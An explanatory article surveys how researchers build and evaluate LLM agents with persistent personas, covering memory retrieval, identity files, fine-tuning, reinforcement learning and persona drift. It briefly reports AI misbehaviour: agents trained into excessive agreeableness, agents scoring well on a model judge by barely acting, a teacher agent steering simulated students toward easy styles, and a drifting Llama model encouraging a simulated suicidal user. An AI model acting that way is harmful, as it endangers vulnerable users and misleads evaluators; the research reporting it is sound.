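# Evaluating the behavioural realism of language-model agents with persistent identities and roles

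## What simulated agents are and what counts as realistic behaviour

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. A simulated agent is a language model, given instructions and usually a memory, that plays a person or role and chooses what to say or do. An agent's behavioural realism is how closely its behaviour matches that of the person, population or role it represents, in the situations they would ordinarily meet. This realism matters in practice because companies and researchers now pretest surveys, products and public messages on simulated people before asking real ones, and some propose not asking real people at all.

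Joan Pruitt, a retired librarian of 71, is a hypothetical agent in a small simulated town like the one in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). The simulation covers several weeks of simulated time. Joan's persona is the description that the agent works from: she is a widow, careful with money, loyal to the branch library she ran for thirty years, and short with people who waste her time. She also has a role, meaning a social position and the conduct that goes with it. On Tuesdays she volunteers at the library, where people expect her to find the large-print shelf and keep quiet about what they borrow.

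A simulated agent's persistent identity is whatever stays attributable to it from week to week. For an agent playing a widow, this can include her late husband's name, her low opinion of the mayor, her walk before breakfast, and her promise in the first week to drive a neighbour to the eye clinic in the third. The underlying model retains none of this between calls, so separate software has to store it and include the relevant part in each prompt.

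### What the agents are for, and what unrealistic behaviour costs

Social simulation is the use closest to Joan's town. Researchers fill a community with agents and watch how rumours spread or opinions shift, but each agent's errors become the next agent's input. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, describe how flaws in single outputs can spread through conversation and shared memory to produce plausible-looking patterns across a town, such as a consensus that no real town would have reached. Experiments in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) showed that simulations were less accurate when the agents' opening opinions were further from a human starting point. Many simulations assign opening opinions at random, so they are wrong from the first round. Demographic and personality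 details made no significant difference to accuracy in the experiments.

Other agents stand in for study participants. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) describes a city office that tests the wording of a flood evacuation alert on simulated residents, since it cannot stage a flood. A real resident who distrusts the authorities might ignore a text message from the council but leave at once when her sister rings. If her persona includes "distrusts authorities", the model predicts that no wording will work, and if the persona omits it, the model predicts that every wording will. An office that relies on these predictions may choose a message that fails to persuade the residents who most need to leave.

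A third use is testing other AI systems. A user simulator is an agent that plays the customer so that developers can test a service system without hiring people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept one shopping assistant fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. The assistant's measured success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The study also tested the assistant with real customers. On tasks where it had failed in all five trials with the simulated customer, it succeeded with American participants 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated trials, it succeeded with real customers only 39.0% of the time. A developer relying on the simulator would therefore have worried about the wrong tasks, although the sizes of these gaps are rough because each difficulty level had only three tasks.

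Long-lived assistants and companions differ from other agents because users have relationships with them, so a break in character affects those users directly. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of an online community of companion users, describes people tracking changes in a companion's personality even when the company had announced no new version. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares what users wrote on Reddit before and after 30 occasions on which a platform altered or ended its companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately. This evidence bears only indirectly on realism. Some of the events were shutdowns, and the study included lesser changes only where there was already a record of users reacting badly. But the increases were larger when a change did more damage to the features that sustained the relationship,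 which suggests that continuity is a large part of what these users value.

Some uses require much more realism than others. Taillandier and colleagues consider agents well suited to educational games, where a plausible and engaging character is enough, but unsuited to precise numerical forecasts, such as those for elections. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built simulated witnesses for lawyers to practise questioning. They scored usefulness and realism separately, because a witness can be difficult in instructive ways without resembling a real one.

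### Believability, consistency and fidelity

Believability, consistency and fidelity are different properties, though all three sound like synonyms for realism. Believability is an observer's impression that the agent acts like a person, whether or not any real person would act that way. Park and colleagues trace the idea to animated film and its "illusion of life". Consistency means that the things an agent says and does don't contradict each other. Fidelity means that the agent matches a stated target, such as a written persona or a real person's answers.

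An agent can be believable but lack fidelity. Suppose a visitor with an hour to fill asks Joan about her career, and the agent charms the visitor with a warm, funny story about a book returned forty years late. Joan's persona, however, describes a woman who is short with people who waste her time, and nothing in it supports the story. Researchers often measure believability by having people rank transcripts or guess which texts a human wrote. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) surveys both methods. Current models do well on such measures. In one version of the Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and then decides which is the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of cases, according to Taillandier and colleagues. They coin the term "Fluency Fallacy" for a mistake this can lead to, in which an evaluator cannot tell a poor decision from a sound one because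 the agent gives a fluent reason for it.

An agent can be consistent without being believable. If an agent named Joan introduced herself in the same three sentences at the post office, at a funeral and on the telephone to her sister, she would not contradict herself, but nobody would take her for a person. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a real case in *The Chameleon's Limit*, where they had eight models write self-introductions for 1,144 personas, three times each. The most self-consistent model, Qwen3-4B, wrote rigid, templated introductions. MiniMax-M2-Her wrote the most varied ones, but 83% of the variation in their language came from differences among repeated attempts at the same persona rather than differences between personas.

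Fidelity without consistency is the least intuitive combination. A digital twin is an agent built from one real person's data to act as that person would. Suppose the person is a librarian who told one interviewer that she never buys books and another that she had bought three that month. People do contradict themselves like this, and a faithful twin would do so in the same places. A checker that counted contradictions would therefore lower the twin's score for reproducing her behaviour accurately.

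### Why a perfectly consistent agent can be unrealistic

An agent's biographical facts must be consistent, so Joan's husband cannot have two names. Her behaviour should vary, because people behave differently in different company. A real person like Joan might be gentle at the reading desk, sharp at a council meeting and silly with a grandchild, so an agent that is gentle, precise and bookish in all three places is consistent but unrealistic.

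Harry and Feng put numbers on this by splitting the variation in behaviour into parts:

total variation = stable differences between people + each person's differences across situations + noise

The between-person share of variation shows how much behaviour depends on who someone is. Harry and Feng scored five broad personality traits in posts by 1,667 Reddit users, using three posts per user, each from a different forum, and found a between-person share of about 1%. Agents with fixed personas based on these users were far more consistent, with a share of 91%, although they gave ratings instead of writing posts. Naming the forum in the agents' instructions lowered their share only to 80%.

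The 1% figure calls for caution because it depends on a statistical correction for having so few posts per person. An earlier analysis of the same collection, without the correction, attributed 72 to 74% of the variation to changes within a person. People also choose which forums to post in, and anonymous posting may loosen habits that a small town would enforce. The direction of the result agrees with decades of personality research, even if the exact size does not carry over to Joan. More variation alone does not make agents realistic. Harry and Feng also tried agents that first work out which side of a person a situation brings out and then act accordingly. The between-person share fell to 28.5%, closer to real people, but the agents' shifts were still almost unrelated to those of the particular users they represented.

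Agents can also be unrealistic because they are too accurate or know too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) gathers earlier findings that simulated participants answer questions more accurately than people do, and that role-played characters leak knowledge they should not have. An agent playing a patient has the same problem if it has the whole medical file, because its answers, unlike a real patient's, will never conflict with the file. In *OpenHospital*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) therefore define behavioural realism partly by what a patient does not know. Their simulated patients have access only to their own symptoms and history, not to the diagnosis or test reports, and disclose information only when asked a specific question.

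Vetticaden and colleagues apply the same idea to simulated witnesses with a formula. Their system tracks composure, recall and rehearsed performance on scales from 0 to 1. The realism score starts at 1 and loses 0.3 for complete composure, 0.3 for perfect recall and 0.4 for maximum rehearsed performance, which they say resembles coaching. A witness at all three extremes therefore scores zero. The designers chose these weights themselves, so the score reflects their judgement about how witnesses behave rather than measurements of real witnesses.

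### Four things an agent can be compared with

In the third week of a simulation, the town council proposes closing the branch library and spending the money on flood repairs. The agent playing Joan speaks in favour of the proposal. Whether this behaviour is realistic depends on what the evaluator compares it with.

Joan's written description is the most obvious candidate. It makes her loyal to the library, so the speech counts against the agent. *MatrAIx* (2026), a collection of 8.3 billion personas, shows how to check behaviour against a description one attribute at a time. For each of ten attributes that show up in behaviour, it compared personas that declare the attribute with personas that declare its opposite, while everything else varied as in the wider collection. The agents carried out tasks in surveys, chats, websites and desktop applications, and a model judge (a language model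 that scores another model's output) decided whether the attribute showed. Harry and Feng cite an adherence rate of 91.5% for the system. This is the right kind of test for a fictional character, because the description is all the agent has to be faithful to, but it cannot establish that anyone fitting the description exists.

Now suppose that the agent is a digital twin of a real librarian, who told her interviewers that the branch had been past saving since the roof went. The same speech now counts in the agent's favour. But the real librarian might have spoken differently on another evening, so the twin should match more than a transcript. Brunet (2026) argues in *Identity from the Outside* that the target is the range of responses a person might give in a situation, and how likely each one is. On this view, the best twin would sometimes give responses that she didn't give but might have.

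If Joan stands for retired librarians in general, one speech is not enough to judge whether the simulation is realistic. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) describes the usual goal as reproducing the distribution of responses in the population that the model represents. If one retired librarian in five would back the closure, about twenty of a hundred simulated ones should. A simulated population can also match the real one on average but not in how much its members vary. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) replayed an experiment in which hundreds of people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Out of nine models, they picked the one whose overall cooperation came closest to the human record, and it reproduced the early decline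 and later levelling-off. In one version of the game, though, individual cooperation rates varied less among the agents, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17 among the people. Because a simulation can match the population without matching its individual members, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) scores the overall distribution of answers separately from whether each agent gave the same answer as the person it represents.

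The last possibility is that Joan is an invented character rather than a simulation of a real librarian. A company has designed her as a companion who is a blunt, bookish old woman, and her behaviour is judged against that identity. Such an identity can be trained into a model rather than only described in its instructions. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained eleven personas into three models and tracked the result through the models' revealed preferences, because a model's account of itself is unreliable. An evaluator of Joan's speech at the council would need to determine whether it came from her bluntness or from the underlying model's habit of agreeing with whoever made the proposal.

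An agent can keep its memories and still lose its persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reconstructs such a failure in an assistant built on Anthropic's model Claude. The experiments varied whether the software supplied the persona instructions on every turn or only at the start of a session. Without the repeated instructions, the assistant could answer as Claude and treat its persona as a mere label, even though its memories were intact.

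The same agents can meet one of these standards and fail another. Xiao and colleagues assigned personas high, neutral or low levels of five personality traits and checked whether the agents' questionnaire answers matched. In the models that followed their descriptions most closely, the high and low groups were more than 6 standard deviations apart, and in one model they were 13.7 apart. Psychologists call a gap of 2 huge, but that benchmark is somewhat harsh here because people picked for high and low scores also differ more than ordinary groups do. Even so, the agents' gaps exceeded the gap between the top and bottom thirds of a bell curve, which is about 4. However, the model that followed its personas least also produced the population least like the human one.

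An agent can therefore match its description but not the population, so calling it "realistic" has no definite meaning until the evaluator says what it is being compared with. Brunet makes the related point that likeness to a particular person, likeness to humans in general and individuality are logically independent. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) accordingly reports separate results for how closely simulated telephone customers resemble real callers, how faithfully they follow their assigned personas and how useful they are for exposing a service agent's weaknesses.

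A test of ordinary conduct samples the situations Joan would usually meet and measures how she usually behaves in them, while an adversarial test searches for an input that makes her fail. Brunet similarly distinguishes an agent's score with a typical judge from its score with the most discerning judge, saying that the two scores "answer different questions".

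## How an agent is given an identity and made to keep it

Developers can write an agent's identity into its prompt, store it outside the model and fetch it when needed, or train it into the model. These methods stabilise different parts of an identity, so developers often combine them.

### A persona in the prompt

The simplest method is to put the persona in the text the model receives before the conversation starts. The model uses its training to fill in whatever the persona leaves out, such as how Joan talks about her husband and what she does when somebody insults her.

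A longer prompt leaves less for the model to fill in. Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Persona*, assume that any behaviour missing from the prompt will degrade over time, so they write a character as three layers of instructions. The outer layer sets rules for visible behaviour, such as answering in short sentences. The middle layer covers what the character reveals only under certain conditions. Joan, for example, might admit to being lonely, but only to someone who has earned her trust. The inner layer contains motives that shape every reply but must never be stated, such as Joan's fear that nobody has needed her since she retired. Further instructions tell the model to count the turns and move the character between stages, for example from guarded to cooperative.

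Dror and colleagues tried this on two teenage characters, one for training clinicians and one for training parents. They scored how closely the conversations resembled human dialogue in repetition, attention to new topics and emotional language. The characters scored 0.92 and 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for the best existing collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The layers may not explain the difference, because the characters' developers played the clinician and the parent, some of the chatbots ran on much older models, and nobody tested the same characters with a short prompt.

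The starting description stays the same as long as the software includes it in the prompt on every call, but it does not record what happens afterwards. Joan's promise to drive her neighbour to the eye clinic is not in her persona, so the agent cannot keep the promise once that conversation is no longer in the prompt. The description can also influence behaviour less as an interaction grows longer.

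### A memory store with retrieval

The architecture that Park and colleagues built for their simulated town became the standard way to give agents a past. They populated the town with 25 agents, all running on GPT-3.5, and wrote a paragraph describing each agent's job, character and relationships. The software split each paragraph into statements and stored them as the agent's first memories.

Everything an agent then does or notices goes into its memory stream, a list of records in plain English. Each record carries the time of its creation and the time when the software last retrieved it. The stream soon becomes too long to fit in a prompt, so the software scores every record against the current situation and passes on the highest-scoring ones:

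score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every simulated hour since the last retrieval.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the record is created. Tidying a room gets 2, and asking someone on a date gets 8.
- Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. The software turns both texts into lists of numbers and calculates their cosine similarity, which is higher for texts with similar meanings.

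The software rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights (the α terms) to 1.

Suppose that on the twentieth day Joan's neighbour calls to ask whether she is free tomorrow morning. The table gives invented scores for four of Joan's memories, with the raw value first in each cell and the rescaled value second.

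| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council wants to close the library | 24 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.32 → 0.20 | 2.09 |
| Joan promised her neighbour a lift to the eye clinic | 336 | 0.19 → 0.11 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Joan bought stamps | 2 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Joan is short with people who waste her time | 480 | 0.09 → 0.00 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.35 → 0.25 | 0.75 |

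If the prompt has room for two memories, the model receives the closure and the promise. The promise is two weeks old, but it ranks high enough to be included because it is relevant. The only line from Joan's persona ranks last, below the stamps.

Retrieval alone produces shallow answers. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a student agent, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose the dormitory neighbour he passed most often. The architecture therefore adds reflection, which runs whenever the importance scores of recent events total more than 150. This happens about two or three times a day. The model receives the 100 latest records and proposes three general questions about them. The software retrieves memories for each question, and the model draws conclusions from those memories, citing the records that support each conclusion. The conclusions go back into the memory stream,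 where later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

The last component is planning. An agent that decides only what to do at the present moment can choose actions that are each plausible but make no sense together. Klaus, for example, ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. In the full architecture, the model first drafts the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan also goes into the memory stream. After each new observation, the model decides whether the agent should continue with the plan or react. If the agent reacts, the model rewrites the plan from that point.

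### How Park and colleagues evaluated the architecture

After two simulated days, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises such as a burning breakfast, and their views of other agents. The agents answered the same questions under the full architecture and three reduced versions of it. Paid online workers also each watched a replay of one agent's life and wrote answers in its voice. A hundred raters then ranked the five sets of answers by believability. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games in which a higher score means winning more comparisons.

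| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Online workers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the online workers and the version without any memory. The reduced versions answered from memories that the full version had gathered, so they probably did better than they would have if they had lived through the two days themselves. The full version's win over the human workers means less than it seems to, because the workers were not expert writers and Park and colleagues included them only as a check on basic competence. The raters also judged how believable the answers were, and there was no real Klaus to check them against.

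The errors were often partial. An agent called Tom knew what he meant to discuss at a Valentine's Day party but was unsure whether there was a party. Another, Yuriko, said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, because the model had learned about the economist of that name. Some agents walked into shops after closing time or into an occupied single-person bathroom. Five of the twelve agents invited to the party came. Four of the others said in interviews that they were interested, but they had made no plan to go.

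A memory store keeps events and promises, but it can also keep suggestions that pull an agent away from its original character. Other agents suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event to Isabella, the party's host. These did not match her interests, but she rarely refused, and she later said that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training had made the agents too cooperative.

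### A separate identity record

The town's architecture stores the statements that define an agent as ordinary memories, which compete for retrieval with records of everything that has happened since. A memory counts as recent only if the software keeps retrieving it, so a trait left unused becomes less likely to be retrieved. The prompts include a summary of the agent's character, but the model generates it from the agent's memories, and Park and colleagues expected it to change as records accumulated. Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) argue in *ID-RAG* that trivial recent events can overshadow core traits in this way and leave an agent too easily influenced by others.

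Their remedy is to store identity separately and search it separately. The name stands for identity retrieval-augmented generation, meaning that the software looks up facts about the agent before the model writes. The identity record is a graph, a network of short facts such as "Joan – is loyal to – the branch library". At each step, the software:

1. takes in what the agent has just observed and retrieves related memories;
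2. combines these into a working memory, the text on which the model will base its next action;
3. has a language model decide which kinds of identity fact matter now, such as values or political beliefs;
4. finds those facts in the graph and turns them into sentences;
5. adds the sentences to the working memory and asks the model for an action.

When the council proposes closing the library, Joan's loyalty to it no longer has to score higher than the stamps. The full design also has a step that updates the graph and an optional check that blocks actions that contradict the graph, but Platnick and colleagues tested neither.

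They tested the retrieval in a simulated mayoral election with two candidates, two voters and an agent spreading disinformation. They averaged four runs for each condition, each lasting seven simulated hours. In the baseline, the candidates' identities came from general memory, as in Park and colleagues' town. In the second condition, the candidates received facts selected from their graphs, and in the third they received the whole graph every time. At each step, a candidate took a 20-question quiz about its own identity, scored by how close its answers were in meaning to the correct ones. With GPT-4o mini, selecting facts raised the final scores from 0.51 to 0.58 for one candidate and from 0.52 to 0.60 for the other.

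These gains are modest and may come partly from the test itself, because the agents with selected facts could consult their graphs during the quiz. The graphs were small, with 16 or 17 nodes each, and the researchers wrote them by hand and never changed them during a run. Results over seven steps are also weak evidence about how an agent would behave over months.

Selecting facts also shortened the simulations, by 19% with GPT-4o and 58% with GPT-4o mini, mainly because the agents got stuck in fewer repetitive conversations. GPT-4o finished fastest when it received the whole graph, but GPT-4o mini took 409 minutes with the whole graph and 218 with selected facts. A weaker model may therefore benefit more from a short, relevant reminder.

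A separate record keeps the core facts from getting lost, but the agent may still fail to act on them. Platnick and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well each action fitted the candidate's identity. An agent can score well on such a measure by doing very little. When the agents ran on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the ratings stayed near 9 out of 10 in every condition, even though the agents kept repeating themselves and the election hardly progressed.

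### Identity files

If an identity record is short, the software can load all of it. Many personal assistants that run for weeks now load theirs from a text file. *Agent runtime*, part of the documentation for OpenClaw, a widely used program that runs such assistants, lists separate files for the agent's persona, its name, its user and its long-term memory. On the first turn of each new session, the program copies these files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. It truncates large files. The default persona file contains a note that the agent will "wake up fresh" each session and that the files are how it persists.

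Developers disagree about what the persona file should contain. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends including tone, opinions, humour and boundaries, but warns against a life story. A file for Joan would hold her bluntness but not her husband's name, which would have to go into memory. Ada, an agent described in *Measuring What Persists* (2026), has a fuller "card" that lists eleven values and how each can go wrong. At every call, the software adds one fixed sentence about Ada's identity, along with replies from past sessions that show her manner.

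These systems usually separate who the agent is from what it has learned. In Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, the user edits the persona file while the agent writes notes about the user, and neither file is used to update the other. *SemaClaw* (2026) keeps the persona fixed for the agent's lifetime but lets the agent switch between projects, each with its own working context. The separation fails if the agent can rewrite its persona file, as some set-ups allow.

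Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, measured how much an agent's persona file matters. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Among agents that differed only in their persona files, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words for a terse "Oracle" to 261 for an "Explainer". Four agents with the same default file but different models averaged between 96 and 216 words, so the model also affected length. Each condition had only one agent, and an instruction to be brief directly affects length, so these figures show control over style more than over character.

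A persona file on disk has no effect unless the software includes it in the model's input. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, an assistant received its persona only at the start of a session, followed by a series of automatic check-in messages, and 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one failure. When the software supplied the persona on every turn, none of 20 sessions did. Restoring the persona repaired all ten sessions in which the researcher tried it. The conversation could also sustain the persona briefly. After a rich exchange with a person, all 20 sessions stayed in character on the next turn without the file.

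Reloading an identity file keeps its facts available across sessions, but the wording of a question affects which of them the agent mentions. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave agents invented identities, each descended from a "parent" identity, and reloaded the file for every conversation. Asked directly, the agents named the parent in 48 of 48 answers. Asked to describe who they were and where they came from, they named it in 1 of 48. Leaving it out is not necessarily a mistake, since people also choose what to mention when they introduce themselves. In a follow-up with eight identities, explicitly asking for the parent, the agent's name and its form of address for its collaborator raised the number of self-descriptions that included all three from none to seven of eight.

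### Fine-tuning

Unlike the methods described so far, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample conversations. Developers can use this to train one character into a model, as *Open Character Training* did with each of its eleven personas, or to make a model better at playing whatever persona the prompt describes.

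Training can make a manner of speaking part of the model's default behaviour, so the agent needs fewer reminders to keep it up. But training is poorly suited to storing facts that change. Developers won't retrain the model each time Joan makes a promise, so the agent still needs a memory store. A model trained to imitate examples also copies their faults, including any contradictions, and fine-tuned personas can still do badly when someone questions them.

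### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model's replies are scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* to make simulated people stick to their personas. Such training usually improves an assistant and treats the simulated user as part of the environment, but they trained the simulated user and held its conversation partner fixed.

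The reward came from a model judge, which compared each reply with the written persona and gave it 1 if they were consistent and 0 if they were not. The score for a whole conversation is the average:

prompt-to-line consistency = (number of replies consistent with the persona) ÷ (number of replies)

If eight of Joan's ten replies fit her description, she scores 0.8. During training, the judge scored each reply separately, given the conversation so far. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured whether replies contradicted earlier ones and whether answers to questions about the persona stayed the same, but did not train on these measures. They chose prompt-to-line consistency partly because it matched human judgement well. The judge agreed with human raters 75% of the time in casual conversation and about 90% in the other two settings. The raters agreed with each other 71 to 75% of the time.

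In the casual setting, the agent had a life story and personality traits to maintain. In the teaching setting, it played a student with one of 27 learning styles, because the teacher had talked earlier simulated students into whatever style was easiest to teach. In the therapy setting, it played a patient with a condition such as depression or grief. Untrained models tend to recover after a few kind words from the therapist, which makes them useless for practising therapy.

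The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Training raised prompt-to-line consistency by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. These gains are relative, since the untrained model had already scored about 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 in an earlier comparison. The method also beat supervised fine-tuning and a method that learns from a fixed set of replies marked good or bad. Consistency stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

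The main result uses the same measure that the training rewarded, so that measure was the most likely to improve. A human evaluation supported the result but covered only ten conversations. The experiments did not cover agents that return for later sessions, so a trained Joan would still need a memory store to keep her promise in the third week.

A larger problem is that the reward treats identity as fixed. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that it may penalise justified changes in tone or outlook. The training is meant to stop a simulated patient from recovering after two sympathetic sentences, but the reward could also penalise a patient who improves gradually over a long course of therapy, as many real patients do.

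## Why personas fade in long runs and how the fading is measured

Persona drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned persona as an interaction grows longer. Suppose a neighbour spends an hour asking Joan about the library. Her first reply is "Open till five. What do you want?" By the tenth she is explaining the opening hours in full, and by the thirtieth she thanks the neighbour for a thoughtful question and lists three ways to support the branch. She still calls herself Joan and gets her facts right, but she is no longer impatient. This can happen even though the software includes her full persona in the prompt on every call.

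Researchers have proposed four main causes of persona fading: waning attention to the opening instructions, a return to the model's default character, imitation of the conversation partner, and a trained tendency to please. Several can operate at once, and few experiments separate them cleanly.

### Waning attention to the opening instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this fading in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. For example, one might have to answer only in French and the other to sound joyful. They wrote 100 such instructions, each with a test question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. At each round, they replaced the partner's latest message with the test question and had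 the agent answer it.

In 200 conversations, agents running on LLaMA2-chat-70B followed their own instructions less and less over eight rounds and gradually began to follow their partner's. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models are long out of date, and many of the instructions concerned language or format rather than character, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs all the earlier text when it produces the next word. The weights add up to 1, so the prompt's share is:

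π = sum of the attention weights on the system prompt

They tracked π in one component of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. It stayed almost level while the agent wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, π would have shrunk steadily with every word. The partner's messages therefore seem to contribute more to the drop than length alone.

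The prompt's share of attention fell as the agents drifted, but this does not prove that one caused the other. To test for a causal link, Li and colleagues raised the share and checked whether behaviour improved. Their method, split-softmax, replaces the prompt's share, π, with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and reduces the other weights to compensate. With k = 0.5, a prompt that had 9% of the attention gets 30%, because the square root of 0.09 is 0.3. The agents followed their instructions better but did worse on a test of general knowledge. This fits the attention explanation, although strengthening the prompt might counteract drift from any cause.

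### Return to the default character

Waning attention would explain why a persona weakens, but not what replaces it. In *Persistent Personas?* (December 2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues investigated this by having seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the office manager Michael Scott, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They also ran each model without a persona.

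The user's messages came from fixed lists, so there was no second agent whose character could drift or influence the persona. One kind of conversation used interview questions about the character's life, and the other used requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first message to the end, and asked the same test questions after each cut. A model judge also rated the replies within the conversations for knowledge of the character, style and staying in character.

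All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user made practical requests. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for the amount of text. Joan would probably stay in character longer with a neighbour who asks about her career than with one who wants help filling in forms.

The characters' scores on a personality interview also drifted away from the intended values and towards those of the model without a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues then used software to find word patterns that distinguished the characters' replies from those of the model without a persona. At the start, "Magnificent" marked the boastful hunter Gaston, while "As an AI" marked the model without a persona. After a full conversation, the software found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns.

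A developer who tracked only safety and helpfulness could mistake this reversion for progress, because the scores could rise while the persona disappeared. Before any conversation, the model playing Lestat gave an in-character answer to a question about killing someone painfully, but after 102 rounds it refused. Its answers to general requests in the interview conversations also improved, approaching the quality of the plain model's.

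Larger models lost less of their personas, but even the largest ones drifted. The conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and the scripted users could not react to what the characters said. The models' training data also included material about these characters, whereas the only information a model has about Joan is in its prompt, so her persona may be harder to sustain.

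*Tracing the Persona Circuit* (2026) examines what happens inside a model during role-play and finds that drift often occurred when the signal for the persona was present but too weak to override the default assistant behaviour. Strengthening that signal as the model wrote, without retraining it, made characters more consistent in long conversations and largely preserved general reasoning. Waning attention and a return to the default may therefore be parts of one process, in which the prompt loses influence and behaviour learned in training takes over.

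### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure how close a model is to its default character from its internal activity. While a model produces a word, each layer of its network holds a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers used these to find a direction in three open models:

1. They wrote instructions for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had the model answer 240 questions in each role, using five versions of the instructions.
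2. A model judge identified the replies in which the model had taken on the role, and the researchers discarded the rest.
3. They averaged the activations over each role's replies, which gave one list of numbers per role.
4. They did the same for replies that the model gave as itself.
5. They subtracted the average across the roles from the model's own average.

Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across roles

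A reply's projection onto the axis measures how far its activations extend in that direction, and higher values are more assistant-like. To check that the direction affected behaviour, Lu and colleagues shifted the activations along it. Shifting them away from the assistant end made the models more likely to identify as the characters they were playing. When told to be an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but after the shift it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

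They then tracked the models, with no persona assigned, through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. They moved furthest after messages in which the user disclosed emotional distress, demanded that the model reflect on itself, or asked for writing in a particular voice. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B began by describing its purpose as giving assistance and ended by encouraging a simulated user who was expressing suicidal thoughts.

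The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. A model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said, so some apparent drift may be a response to a run of similar messages and could reverse if the user changed the subject.

These models drifted away from the assistant persona, whereas Lestat and the others drifted towards it. The results are compatible because these models started as the default assistant and the others started as assigned characters. The practical requests that keep a default assistant in character would draw a model playing Joan out of that role.

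### Drift during long working sessions

The 15-turn conversations are short compared with the sessions programmers now have with AI agents. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 donors. Most were software development sessions, and the longest ran to thousands of steps. They copied a session at chosen points and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might now answer "Python".

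To separate the effect of real work from the effect of length, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. A model judge scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In a test using one long session, 17 of 23 models from ten organisations had a gap of at least 0.30. Across the full collection, drift was already present at the first measured point and then declined slightly. Compaction, in which the software replaces older history with a summary, made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 over 169 occasions. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had effects of similar size, so the cause was working material in general rather than one session's history.

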